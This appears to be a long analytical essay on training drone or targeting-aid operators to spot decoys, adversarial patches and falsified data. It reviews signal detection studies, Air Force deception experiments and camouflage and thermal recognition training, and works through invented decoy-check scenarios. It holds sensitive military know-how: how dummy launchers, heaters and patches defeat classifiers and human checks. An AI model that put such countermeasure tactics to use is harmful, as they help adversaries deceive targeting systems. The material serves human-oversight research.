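In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When at most 30% of images contained a target, rather than about half, people's criterion shifted towards saying "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably.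 The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

Experience did not clearly protect people from the low prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity cards, which were meant to deceive, when these were rare. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people wrongly declared a match in 45% of non-matching pairs when matches and non-matches were equally common, and in 70% when non-matches were rarer. Forensic trainees did not differ reliably from novices.

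For training, the question is whether the shift persists after the prevalence changes. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, trained students to find dangerous objects in X-ray images of luggage. Every bag contained one for the first group, half did for the second and a fifth did for the third. All of them then took the same test, in which a fifth of the bags contained an object. These are the results when the test objects were new to the students:

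| Training bags with a dangerous object | Objects found | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 42% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 56% | 19% | 1.02 |
| 20% | 48% | 17% | 1.01 |

The students who had never seen a harmless bag found the most objects, but they resemble trainee B because their sensitivity was no better than the other groups' and they raised false alarms on more than two-fifths of the harmless bags. (The paper's table gives 2% instead of 17% for the last group, but 17% fits the reported *d′*.) Applying the formula above to these average rates gives a *c* of about −0.2 for the first group, 0.4 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The published values of *c* are higher and look more like likelihood ratios, but they put the groups in the same order.

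In another experiment, the researchers showed each group 100 dangerous objects during training, so that the number seen could not explain the difference between groups. Students trained only on bags containing these objects still raised false alarms on 33% of harmless bags, compared with 16% for students trained with dangerous objects in 20% of bags. Having seen far fewer bags in total may have contributed to their higher rate. With about 11 students per group, neither experiment found a reliable difference in criterion (how readily students called a bag dangerous) between training at 50% and at 20%. Including some sound cases in training may therefore matter more than matching the operational rate exactly.

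People may keep acting on what they learned in training even after being told that conditions have changed. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students act as firefighters and remove explosive cylinders from a smoke-filled virtual building. On average, either two or six of the 25 cylinders were explosive. Students who had trained with six and then searched with two removed more harmless cylinders than students who had trained with two, even though the researchers had told the first group to expect far fewer explosive ones. An alarm and the threat of explosions made no clear difference. Removing a harmless cylinder had little downside beyond lost time, so some students may have removed cylinders just to be safe.

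Airport screeners show this shift too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that screeners were more willing to report a threat in a run of bags with few threats if that run followed one with many. Airports might welcome this, because missing a weapon is so dangerous. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

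None of these experiments used a targeting aid, and in most of them nobody was trying to deceive the participants. The results support the prediction that operators fresh from an exercise full of decoys will reject too many correct marks when decoys are scarce, but they can't be used to estimate how many or for how long. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Exercises usually provide this feedback but combat rarely does, so operators may quickly learn a level of suspicion in training and have little chance to correct it later.

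Tai and colleagues suggest changing the prevalence regularly during training. This would suit drone crews because the enemy decides how many decoys to set out. Blair (2006), in *From the Field*, recommends assessing lie-detection courses for both sensitivity and bias before wider use, and found that telling trainees about bias could reduce it.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of deception training would have to assess operators as they oversee the targeting aid, not just record that they attended the course. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests of people actually overseeing an AI system take considerable resources.

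The test needs plenty of sound cases. With only 20, trainee A would reject about one and trainee B five or six, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Some of the sound cases should look suspicious, such as a real launcher with a cold engine, or operators could score well by rejecting anything odd. A realistic rate of deception is harder to arrange. If 1% of marks are deceived, an operator has to judge 2,000 marks to meet 20 deceptions, which takes about 11 hours at 20 seconds each. The staff could instead measure sensitivity in a session with many deceptions and count false rejections in a separate session with very few.

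The test should use deceptions that the trainees have not met before. In the luggage experiments, students tested on the objects they had trained on had an average *d′* between 1.95 and 2.63, compared with 0.78 to 1.27 for students tested on new objects, even though the new objects came from the same two categories, metal tools and sharp glass. A decoy that exploits an unfamiliar sensor could be even harder to spot.

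The tests before and after training also have to be equally difficult. The staff can prepare two sets of cases and give them to half the operators in one order and to the rest in the reverse order. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a study of a game that teaches people to recognise misinformation, used this precaution and found no reliable gain in telling true headlines from false ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains how the choice of test items alone can make a change in bias look like a benefit.

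A comparison group should train for the same length of time on the aid's ordinary errors, caused by rain, clutter or unfamiliar terrain, with the same number of wrong marks and the same feedback. If both groups become equally good at spotting deception, the benefit came from general practice in checking the aid, not from facing the opposing force. The test should also include ordinary errors for both groups. An operator who rejects an ordinary error is correct but has not shown that they can recognise deception, so staff should leave these errors out of both rates and report them separately.

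Operators should take another test weeks later, with new deceptions and no refresher beforehand. Madhavan and colleagues tested their students immediately after training, so their results cannot show whether the extra suspicion would have faded. Testing operators after a period of normal duty would show whether they still recognise deception and whether their suspicion has adjusted to the number of decoys they actually meet.

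Concealed targets that the aid has missed need a separate score. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best use of an aid involves two cut-offs, one for when it gives an alert and another for when it does not. A trainee might learn to reject dummy launchers but become so absorbed in checking the aid's boxes that they overlook vehicles without one, and a combined score could hide this. To calculate *d′* for missed targets, the staff also need to count the occasions when an operator could have reported a vehicle that was not there, but continuous video has no natural number of these. The staff can create them by cutting the flight into short clips, some with a vehicle that the aid has missed and many with none, and asking after each clip whether the operator saw an unmarked vehicle.

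## What happened when military trainees were given manipulated data?

Several experiments at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, come fairly close to such a test. Most date from 2001 and 2002, before the current kind of targeting aid existed. Participants dealt with falsified radar reports or an aid of doubtful reliability, not with dummy launchers or adversarial patches.

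These experiments resemble deception training in that an enemy may have tampered with what the computer shows, the operator has little time, and checking takes effort. The results are therefore useful evidence on whether warnings and lessons make people more willing to doubt a computer, but much weaker evidence on whether people can learn to recognise a decoy. A falsified radar report may contradict another report on the same screen, whereas a good decoy can look real to both the software and the operator.

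### Warnings and classroom training

The clearest result comes from *Inside the Fence*, a field experiment by Biros, George and Zmud (2005). They studied professionals who made decisions using computer data, some of which had been manipulated. They compared traditional classroom training, warnings that the data might be poor, and warnings combined with just-in-time training, which people receive shortly before they need it.

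Classroom training did not change the detection of manipulated data or the number of false alarms. Warnings improved detection, both alone and with just-in-time training, but people raised more false alarms when the two were combined. Even the best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data.

The article says that classroom training did not raise people's "sensitivity", but it uses the word for alertness to possible manipulation. This is closer to a lower criterion than to a higher *d′*. If detection rose from 10% to 25%, for example, *d′* would have gone up if false alarms rose from 2% to 5%, but slightly down if they rose to 8%. (Only the 25% comes from the experiment, and there it describes the best detectors.)

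The extra suspicion had drawbacks. People who raised more false alarms did their task less accurately. Those who found more of the manipulated data did it more accurately but spent longer on each problem, and an operator with 20 seconds to judge a box on a screen may not have the extra time.

One practical advantage of warnings over training is that a commander can withdraw them. The commander can tell operators that the enemy has just received a shipment of dummies, and later that the dummies have gone. However, the luggage and firefighting experiments suggest that people may be slow to adjust, and the results from Biros and colleagues don't show how quickly a warning wears off.

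Biros had reached a similar conclusion in his 1998 dissertation. Autrey (2001) reports in *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* that Biros found people generally trusting and easy to deceive. Experience with the information system and suspicion prompted by the situation both improved detection, but training did not. Productivity fell. The dissertation and the later article may describe the same participants, so they may not be independent results.

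In another military scenario, participants might be deceived by other players. In *Task performance under deceptive conditions*, Biros, Hass and colleagues put 108 people into teams of three and gave the members similar instructions but different goals. They examined how warnings about deceptive players and the way the team communicated related to perceived deception and the team's score. The study applies less well to a targeting aid, because people can judge a teammate by motives and by how a message is worded.

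### Falsified tracks in an air-defence game

Autrey, an Air Force captain whom Biros supervised, tested training more directly. She recruited 32 of the institute's graduate students, and each commanded a simulated air-defence unit in Taiwan. Aircraft appeared on a map as tracks, symbols showing position, speed and direction. Participants also received messages about the tracks from radars and over a computer network. They had to decide which aircraft were hostile, state how confident they were, and either shoot each aircraft down or let it through. If the sources disagreed, they were supposed to press a button to report a discrepancy.

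Every participant played two 20-minute runs. The first had 43 tracks, 21 of them with a discrepancy, and the second had 32 tracks, 16 with a discrepancy. Between the runs, three of the four groups listened to a short lesson based on Information Manipulation Theory, which describes how people mislead others by altering the content of a message.

One lesson taught participants to look for contradictions between a radar's report on an aircraft and the network's report on the same aircraft. Another taught them to check the number of messages. Each track should have produced between one and three, so none or more than three might indicate an attack. One group had both lessons, two groups had one each, and the fourth had neither.

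| Lesson | People | Discrepancies reported, first run | Second run | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 7 | 21.6% | 17.3% | −4.3 |
| Contradictions only | 9 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0.0 |
| Number of messages only | 8 | 19.5% | 28.0% | +8.5 |
| None | 8 | 15.6% | 23.2% | +7.6 |
| Everybody | 32 | 15.7% | 18.8% | +3.1 |

The average participant reported about three falsified tracks in each run. The group that learned to count messages did best in the second run, but it gained only 0.9 points more than the group that learned nothing. No group's change from the first run to the second was statistically reliable.

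In the second run, the group with the lesson on contradictions reported fewer discrepancies than the untrained group, a difference that Autrey calls marginally significant. She suggests that the lesson may have added to their mental workload. But this group had also reported only 7.6% of discrepancies in the first run, before any training, so the gap may have more to do with who was in the group.

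With so few people, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Based on the thesis's standard errors, learning to count messages could have made second-run performance anywhere from 9 points worse to 18 points better than having no lesson. The second run also had fewer aircraft than the first, so the untrained group may have improved partly because the task was easier, as well as through practice.

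Autrey scored only the accurate reports and gives no figures for false ones, so readers cannot calculate *d′* or *c*. A participant who reported every track would have scored 100%. The first run had 22 unmanipulated tracks and the second had 16, enough to estimate a false-report rate for each group.

Before the first run, Autrey warned all the participants, including the untrained group, that an enemy might manipulate their information, and the scenario described a successful Chinese attack of this kind. The comparison between the groups therefore measures what a short lesson adds to a general warning. Biros and colleagues had found an improvement from a warning alone, but this comparison does not measure that effect.

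### Why the lesson may have failed

Autrey calls her results inconclusive and offers many possible reasons. The most serious is that the trainees may not have understood the lesson. They gave 9 right answers out of 16 on each question about contradictions, and 8 out of 15 on each question about the number of messages. She marked the answers only after the experiment, too late to correct any misunderstanding.

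The participants were also tired and overloaded. A session took 90 to 100 minutes, and the second run began after an hour or more. They had to watch three radars at once with only about ten minutes of hands-on practice with the system. Some had come during mid-term exams. The software sometimes crashed during a run, and some colour-blind participants had trouble telling red symbols from green ones.

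The discrepancy button gave no response when pressed, so some people assumed it was broken and stopped using it. Others never understood what it was for. Autrey had also told everyone to aim for the highest game score, although she was measuring their reports. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many falsified tracks people noticed. For example, somebody who spotted a contradiction, ignored the button and correctly shot down the aircraft would have counted as deceived.

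Trainers can avoid this in an exercise with a targeting aid by requiring the operator to accept or reject every mark. They should also tell operators that catching deception is part of the job. Autrey cites a study by Klein and Goodhue (1997) in which people found more errors in data when they had an explicit goal and an incentive to find them. Those errors were accidental, but the same could well apply to planted ones.

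The scoring also let participants avoid comparing the radar with the network, which was the skill the experiment was meant to exercise. The game deducted a point for every second a hostile aircraft spent in the protected airspace, and participants could see their score. Many of them watched whether it was falling to find out if an aircraft was hostile.

Autrey's proposed repeat would fix much of this. It would hide the score until the end, respond to each report, use fewer aircraft and give participants longer to practise. She would recruit people who use similar equipment at work, such as crews of radar aircraft. Since they would know the system, an experimenter could more confidently attribute a low detection rate to the deception rather than to confusion about the controls.

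She also concludes that training may have to be specific to each information system. This is plausible because operators need to know what normal output looks like to recognise abnormal output. For example, three messages about one aircraft are suspicious only if the radars normally send fewer. However, an inconclusive test of one brief lesson cannot show that general lessons fail and specific ones work, and her lessons already included examples from the game's own radars and network.

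### Reminders to stay alert

People who monitor a screen for rare problems tend to notice fewer of them as time passes, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. A lesson or warning at the start of a shift may therefore have little effect by the end. Langhals (2001), in *The Affect of Varying Arousal Methods upon Vigilance and Error Detection*, tried repeated prompts during the task to keep participants alert to manipulated data. He varied the type of prompt because people get used to the same one.

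The type of prompt affected how alert participants became, and age had a smaller effect. Moderate evidence suggested that greater alertness slowed the decline in vigilance. Correct detections and productivity depended mostly on how alertness and vigilance combined, so more prompting did not necessarily lead to more detections.

Prompts might suit a drone crew watching hours of empty farmland, especially when the danger is a hidden vehicle that the aid does not mark. But Langhals's abstract does not mention false reports, and warning a crew every few minutes that the data may be false could easily lead them to report manipulation on weaker evidence. A prompt to open the thermal image would at least give the crew new information rather than only a reason to worry, as a general reminder does.

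His experiment used the same simulation software as Autrey's, and she adapted her scenarios from his and from those of a third student, Fields. The three theses are therefore less independent than they may appear. A confusing display or unstable software could have affected all of them.

### Telling people that the enemy has attacked the aid

Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, studied whether people keep using an aid after hearing of an attack on it. His 40 participants were students from the institute and reserve officer cadets from a nearby university. In a simulation, they directed fighters from a radar aircraft while the aid recommended which fighters to send against which targets. They could accept a recommendation with one click or direct the fighters by hand, which took at least three.

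All participants trained with the aid and rated their trust in it from 1 to 6. Half then read in a briefing that an enemy attack had temporarily disabled the system and that it was working again, but its recommendations might be unreliable. The other half read a similar briefing that did not mention an attack. Within each half, some participants had to deal with about two and a half times as many aircraft as the others. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust again.

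| Workload and briefing | Trust before | Trust after | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low workload, no attack | 4.99 | 4.72 | 82% |
| Low workload, attack | 5.29 | 3.54 | 42% |
| High workload, no attack | 5.00 | 4.90 | 84% |
| High workload, attack | 4.93 | 3.38 | 62% |

People who read about the attack trusted the aid much less and used it less. Across all 40 participants, those who trusted it more tended to accept more of its recommendations, with a correlation of 0.68.

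High workload weakened this link between trust and use. The briefing about the attack was associated with a drop in use of 41 percentage points when people had few aircraft to direct and 22 points when they had many. Among participants who had read about the attack, the busy ones trusted the aid no more than the others did, but they accepted 62% of its recommendations instead of 42%. Among people who had not read about an attack, workload made almost no difference.

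People who distrusted the aid used it more when they were busy, presumably because directing every aircraft by hand took too long. Daly's abstract says that workload had "a negative effect on the positive relationship" between trust and use, which a reader could easily take to mean that busy people used the aid less.

The evidence that workload changed the effect of the briefing is weaker than the thesis implies. Daly compared the groups in pairs and found a reliable difference in use between the two that had read about the attack, but testing this claim requires comparing the 41-point drop with the 22-point drop. A test of that comparison, calculated from his published averages and standard errors, gives a *p*-value of about 0.055. If workload made no difference to the briefing's effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about one experiment in eighteen.

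It is also unclear whether the aid itself became less reliable. A diagram of the design gives its reliability as 100% without an attack and 85% with one, but the procedure describes only the briefing, which raised the possibility of an attack. If the recommendations were as good as before, the briefing made participants reject useful ones. Even if 15% were faulty and participants with few aircraft rejected all of those, they would still have passed over about half of the sound ones.

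Passing over a recommendation is not quite the same as a false rejection. A participant might have sent the same fighter to the same target by hand, losing only a few seconds, whereas an operator who rejects a correct mark on a real launcher may lose the target. Daly did not measure how well participants told bad recommendations from good ones, so his experiment is evidence about suspicion but not about *d′*.

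The result suggests that operators with plenty of time may reject many of the aid's marks after a warning, then accept more of them in a busy battle even though they trust the aid no more than before. A course that tests them only at a comfortable pace could therefore overestimate how often they will overrule the aid in the field. The effect could be less harmful than it sounds, because operators who accept the marks of a mostly accurate aid will usually be right.

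An adversary may also benefit from the distrust. In the model by Fan and his colleagues, an early and obvious trick could help the adversary by making people abandon a good aid. In Daly's study, a paragraph about an earlier attack alone was enough to roughly halve participants' use of the aid when they had time to work without it.

### Attacks and safeguards that had the opposite effect

Fields (2001) had reached a different conclusion a year earlier in *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*. In two command-and-control experiments, he varied the information a system provided and how effective its external safeguards appeared to be. He expected attacks to reduce people's reliance on the system and safeguards to increase it. But the attacks made no difference to people's trusting behaviour, and the safeguards reduced it.

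Daly notes that his own result about attacks contradicts this. One possible explanation is that his briefing explicitly cast doubt on the aid's recommendations, whereas a participant who merely receives altered information may not notice anything wrong. Someone who misses an attack behaves the same way as someone who notices it but decides to trust the system anyway. If this explanation is correct, the disagreement supports the findings on warnings, because people became more suspicious when told to be.

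The result about safeguards is harder to explain. Describing how well a network is protected may remind people that somebody wants to attack it, but this is only a guess. The result does suggest that instructors should not assume reassurance will work. A lecture on how developers hardened an aid against adversarial patches could leave operators more worried about patches than before.

Participants may also fail to check even when they suspect something. Daly reports that people in earlier research on information attacks could contact a source to verify what they saw, but some said they were too busy and others had forgotten the option existed. In a simulator, instructors can detect this problem from the log of which pictures an operator opened. An operator who never looks at the heat picture needs different training from one who misreads it.

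### Sabotage or malfunction?

An operator might react differently to the same error depending on what they think caused it. It could be reasonable to lose more trust in the system after sabotage than after a malfunction, because an enemy can choose when and where to cause the next error.

Bisantz and colleagues (2000) considered how information attacks affect trust in decision aids. Daly cites their work to say that such attacks may reduce both trust and use by making the information seem less reliable. Langhals cites it to say that an attacker can either distort information so that the other side stops trusting its own systems, or hide the distortion so that the other side keeps trusting them and makes bad decisions. Decoys fit the second approach until somebody discovers them, after which they may start to reduce the other side's trust in its systems.

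This does not settle whether the word "attack" matters. In his briefing, Daly stated both that an enemy had interfered with the system and that its recommendations were unreliable. He had no comparison group that read about an ordinary breakdown with the same consequences. The fall in trust from 5.29 to 3.54 might have been just as large if he had blamed a power cut.

In the study by Biros and colleagues, warnings improved detection. The article describes them as warnings of possible poor data quality, which is slight evidence that people do not need to be told about an enemy. But the study did not compare them with warnings that named an enemy, which might have improved detection more.

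To separate the two, an experimenter has to show two groups the same errors from the same aid and change only the explanation. One group is told that dust on the lens has been causing false marks, and the other that the enemy has been setting out decoys. Comparing the two groups' *d′* and *c* would show whether knowing about an enemy helps people look in the right places or only makes them more distrustful in general. However, the explanation has to be believable, and operators who are told about dust may soon stop believing it if they can see that the marked object is a plywood launcher.

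## What can an operator learn to see or check?

In Autrey's experiment, a short lesson on deception did not reliably help people find falsified radar reports. Other researchers gave people long practice on pictures of camouflaged objects or real military vehicles, with feedback after each answer, and many improved a great deal. None of these experiments included decoys, so the case for teaching operators to spot them rests partly on inference.

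### Finding what the aid has missed

Camouflage training is most relevant when the aid marks nothing and the operator must search unaided. With US Army funding, Jay Hegdé and his colleagues in Georgia developed a method that gives trainees almost no instruction and no description of the hidden object. A trainee looks at a computer-generated scene, says whether it contains something that does not belong there, and then learns the right answer. Performance improves over several hundred scenes, even when no scene appears twice. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that 60% of the trainees, who were mostly college and graduate students, became proficient after training for an hour a day for as little as two weeks.

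Branch, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets*, tested six people who had completed this training. The scenes showed fruit, foliage or nuts, and half contained a camouflaged human head or an invented three-dimensional shape. With unlimited viewing time, the average *d′* was 2.39. An unbiased observer with that score would find about 88% of the hidden objects and raise false alarms on about 12% of the scenes without one. When each scene appeared for only a twentieth of a second, the average *d′* was 2.22.

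These six people could also point to the object, although nobody had trained them to locate it. On average they missed its centre by about 1.4 degrees of visual angle in a picture 16 degrees wide. But all six had reached a *d′* of at least 1.95 before the test, so the results describe successful trainees, not everyone who starts the course.

The trainees seem to learn what the background normally looks like. In *Learning to Break Camouflage by Learning the Background*, an earlier study of the method, people improved on new scenes and even on scenes containing new kinds of object. A drone crew that knew what undisturbed farmland looks like might notice a vehicle hidden under a type of net it had never seen. But people in the study also learned to respond to scenes that contained no object but had the statistical properties of a background with one in it. An adversary might exploit this by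 churning up an empty field.

Other studies found that the skill carries over to new pictures. Ang (2013), in *Training and transfer of training in rapid visual search*, describes an experiment by Boot, Neider and Kramer in which trained people found camouflaged targets just as quickly in a different set of images. Neider, Ang and Voss showed their displays too briefly for people to move their eyes, yet their trainees still improved, which suggests that the training sharpened perception itself and not just people's sense of where to look. However, *Training detection of camouflaged targets in natural scenes* (2021) has the subtitle "Backgrounds and targets both matter", so learning the terrain may not be enough.

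Varying the camouflage used in training might help or hinder operators. CREST's *Finding hidden targets*, a summary for security practitioners, reports that practice with one kind of camouflage seems to help with others. Indiana Public Media (2019) describes a computer game in which people hunted for moths. Players learned to find high-contrast patterns faster than patterns that matched the background, and the researchers thought that a mixture of camouflage types might keep predators from learning to overcome any one of them. Both could be true if variety slows learning but makes the skill more general. If so, trainees facing an opposing force that keeps changing its nets may score worse during the course and better afterwards, although nobody has tested this with drone crews.

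CREST also notes that people who know their target is camouflaged still tend to look at whatever stands out. The dummy Kozerog launcher exploited this habit, so practice scenes for operators should include a conspicuous dummy as well as a hidden vehicle. The laboratory scenes were still images with at most one target, whereas a crew may watch moving video for hours. In Jagwire's *Camouflage breakers can find a target in less than a second*, an Army programme manager described real-world visual search as a possible future extension of the training.

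### Recognising vehicles by their heat

A soldier who knows where a real launcher should be hot is more likely to notice a dummy that is hot in the wrong place. O'Kane and O'Connor (1998), in *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training*, report an experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas. They concluded that their software effectively taught the shapes and positions of a vehicle's heat sources, mainly its engine.

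Dyer and O'Kane, in *CVIPlus*, tested a training program of this kind in three experiments with a total of 126 soldiers. The program contained real heat-camera images of 14 vehicles, seen from eight angles and at four ranges. In each experiment the soldiers practised on only six or eight of the vehicles, but the tests before and after training also included others. Scores on heat images rose by an average of 34% for the practised vehicles and 6% for the rest (presumably percentage points). Everyone took the same test twice, so the small gain on unpractised vehicles suggests roughly how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the test.

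This improvement is real skill, but it applies mostly to specific vehicles. An operator who has learned the heat pattern of a T-72 tank may know little about that of a new missile launcher. A general rule such as "a vehicle that has just driven here should have a warm engine" would presumably be more useful for unfamiliar vehicles, but the experiments did not test such rules.

Soldiers also got faster at naming vehicles in heat images, with the average time falling from 15 to 7.7 seconds in the second and third experiments. Changes in viewing conditions made the task harder. In the third experiment, soldiers who had practised at long range scored 85% at short range, while those who had practised at short range scored 71% at long range. In the second experiment, soldiers practised on night images that showed heat as white. They later scored 88% on night images that showed it as black, but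 79% on the equivalent day images, because sunlight changes which parts of a vehicle look hot.

Soldiers also confused vehicles that looked alike. In the first experiment, they learned to recognise vehicles two or three at a time and had to score 79% or 85% to pass. When all eight vehicles then appeared together, scores ranged from 44% for one vehicle to 78% for another. Dyer and O'Kane conclude that training has to mix similar vehicles deliberately. A dummy launcher resembles the real one more closely than other vehicles do, so a course that teaches real launchers first and leaves dummies for a final lecture would probably work badly.

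After a wrong answer, the program's best form of feedback showed the vehicle the soldier had named beside the one in the picture. Soldiers who received this feedback and worked at their own pace later scored 88% on new kinds of image, compared with 79% for those who had timed drills and learned only whether they were right. An instructor could use the same method for decoys by showing the heat image of a dummy beside that of the launcher it imitates.

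Soldiers forget much of a short course within weeks. Heuckeroth, Smith and Shope (1988), in *Target Acquisition and Analysis Training System (TAATS)*, gave soldiers three days of training with slides of 30 vehicles. The 48 soldiers who took all three later tests could name an average of 7.2 vehicles a day or so after training, 4.2 about three weeks later and 5.4 after another three weeks. The partial recovery probably came from a National Guard exercise that brought several of the same vehicles to the base. A group of 13 soldiers who took the whole course twice averaged 10.3 vehicles after the second course but 6.9 six weeks later.

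Soldiers scored much higher on remembering whether a vehicle was friendly or hostile, with averages of 25.0, 23.1 and 24.2 out of 30, but these scores overstate what they remembered. Each vehicle appeared on two slides, and one right answer was enough for credit, so someone who guessed independently on every slide would get about 22.5. On individual slides, where guessing would give 30 out of 60, soldiers classified 40 correctly after training and 36 three weeks later.

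Smith, Heuckeroth and colleagues found in *Target Acquisition and Analysis Training System* that adding movement to the pictures did not help soldiers remember the vehicles in the short term. Their result is about naming vehicles, and movement could still help an operator spot a dummy, because a launcher that should have driven away and hasn't is suspicious whatever its type.

### Seeing a patch and knowing what it did

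An operator may easily notice an adversarial patch and still not know whether it has misled the aid. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) studied a related question by showing people images that had misled a classifier and asking them to guess the machine's label. People chose that label more often than chance would predict. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran new experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and classifiers, and it depended on how the experimenters had chosen the images and designed the task. For some kinds of adversarial image, they found no agreement.

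Operators therefore should not assume they can guess how a classifier will label a strange pattern. They usually do not need to, because the screen already shows a label or no box. They need to recognise the object themselves and compare it with the aid's output.

Suppose 20 trucks carry a patterned sheet on the roof, and the aid correctly marks 12 of them but misses the other eight. One operator has learned that such sheets are enemy patches and overrules the aid whenever one appears, which corrects the eight misses but wrongly rejects the 12 correct marks. Another operator uses the sheet only as a reason to look closely, sees a truck each time, and reports the eight the aid missed. Both noticed every patch, but only the second improved on the aid. An exercise should therefore include patches that fail to fool the aid, such as one seen from the wrong angle, and score operators on their decisions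 about the vehicle rather than on whether they noticed the patch.

It is reasonable to assume that a faint adversarial pattern over a clear photograph of a road sign will not fool a person. The assumption is less safe for a distant vehicle that covers a few pixels, and it does not apply to a wooden launcher built to deceive people. Some engineers nevertheless assume that people are immune to adversarial images in general. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, do so because the attacker aims to change the picture as little as possible.

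### Checking a mark that looks right

When a dummy looks real in one picture, the operator needs a different kind of evidence. Business Insider's *Why ISIS' fake tanks and bearded mannequins won't fool US warplanes* describes mannequins that could pass for fighters in daylight video but showed up cold on a heat camera. According to the article, the coalition would be able to compare satellite pictures, human sources and heat images from drones, though this would take some time.

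An operator can learn more from how an object's temperature changes than from a single heat image. A heavy engine cools slowly after the driver switches it off, whereas thin plywood or rubber quickly warms and cools with the air and sun. Two heat images taken half an hour apart around sunset may therefore distinguish a dummy from a parked launcher. Earlier footage can show how the object arrived. The layout of the unit can also help, since a launcher that stands alone for days with no visiting vehicles is less likely to be real.

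In this example with invented rates, the aid has marked 100 objects as launchers, but 20 are dummies. The engine looks cold on 80% of the dummies and 20% of the real launchers, some of which have been parked for hours. Tracks are missing for 60% of the dummies and 15% of the real launchers, whether or not the engine looks cold. The operator checks the heat image first and replays the drone footage to look for tracks only if the engine looks cold.

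| What the operator has found | Chance that the launcher is a dummy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | Open the heat image |
| Warm engine | 6% | Accept |
| Cold engine | 50% | Look for tracks |
| Cold engine, tracks present | 32% | Accept |
| Cold engine, no tracks | 80% | Reject |

An operator who accepted every mark would make 20 mistakes. One who rejected every launcher with a cold engine would also make 20, by accepting four dummies and rejecting 16 real launchers. With both checks, the operator rejects about ten dummies and two real launchers and makes about 13 mistakes. This requires no special eyesight, but the operator has to remember the procedure and have time to follow it.

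The trained soldiers in Dyer and O'Kane's experiments provide a rough basis for estimating how long the check takes. If an operator also needs about eight seconds to judge a heat image, and another 15 (a guess) to find the tracks, the full check takes 23 seconds. Only 32 of the 100 marks need both steps, so the average is about 13 seconds. A crew that has to turn a camera, fly around a wood or ask another unit for a radar picture will need longer. Waiting half an hour for a second heat image is pointless if the launcher is about to leave.

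The adversary can respond by putting heaters in the dummies. If only 5% of the dummies then look cold, the same procedure rejects 3% of the dummies and 3% of the real launchers. It produces about 22 mistakes, two more than accepting everything. A cold engine is now evidence that a launcher is real, because real launchers are four times as likely as dummies to look cold. An operator who has learned to treat every cold launcher as fake will therefore do worse than one with no training.

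A convincing decoy has to reproduce an object's visual, heat, electromagnetic and radar signatures, according to Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies. Checking for these signatures is useful even if it sometimes fails, because it forces the adversary to use more resources. A heater needs fuel, false tracks need a vehicle and a driver, and a believable battery needs several dummies with traffic between them. But the adversary only has to prepare for the checks it expects, as the American brigade in Germany did with the radio emitters and inflatable guns that The War Zone described.

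The adversary can also change the real target. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) makes this point about missile defence, where sensors must find a warhead among decoys. The defender's computer can match objects to stored descriptions only if somebody knows beforehand what the warhead and decoys will look like. The attacker controls the appearance of both, and could disguise the warhead as well as release balloon decoys. On the ground, a crew could let a real launcher cool, park it on a road and drape it with cheap fabric to make it resemble a dummy.

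Weather affects these checks too. *Environmentally Dependent Countermeasures to Passive Infrared Detection* (1998) describes US Special Forces soldiers trying simple ways to get past heat sensors in winter. Under certain site conditions, people watching the heat images did not notice them. Operators need to practise in conditions where the heat camera is unreliable, or they will trust it as uncritically as they once trusted the aid.

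### Could software do this better?

Software can compare a heat image with a daylight image in a fraction of the eight seconds a person needs, and boredom does not affect it. If it also recognised patches and dummies better than people do, training operators to spot them would be a poor use of their time.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Synthetic Media Detection in Training and Operations* (Cassani, Davinroy and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this objection. The researchers work for Aptima, an American company that helped evaluate software for detecting faked or altered media under a DARPA programme. The evaluation covered more than 100 tasks with pictures, video, sound and text, and over 300 people did comparable tasks. People were right about two-thirds of the time on altered images and 48% of the time on machine-written text, which is slightly worse than guessing. The software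 did better than people on most tasks.

However, software found only 47% of images with part of another picture pasted in, and an average of 71% of deepfake videos. It did worse on videos from newer generators. The paper reports these detection rates without false-alarm rates, so readers cannot calculate *d′*. Software had the most difficulty with contradictions between types of media, such as a picture and its caption. Comparing radar with a heat camera is a different task, but this result is a reason not to assume that combining sources automatically solves the problem.

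The evidence applies best to attacks on the video stream, in which somebody has altered the file. Drone video of a plywood decoy launcher is unaltered, so even a perfect detector of altered media would find nothing wrong with it.

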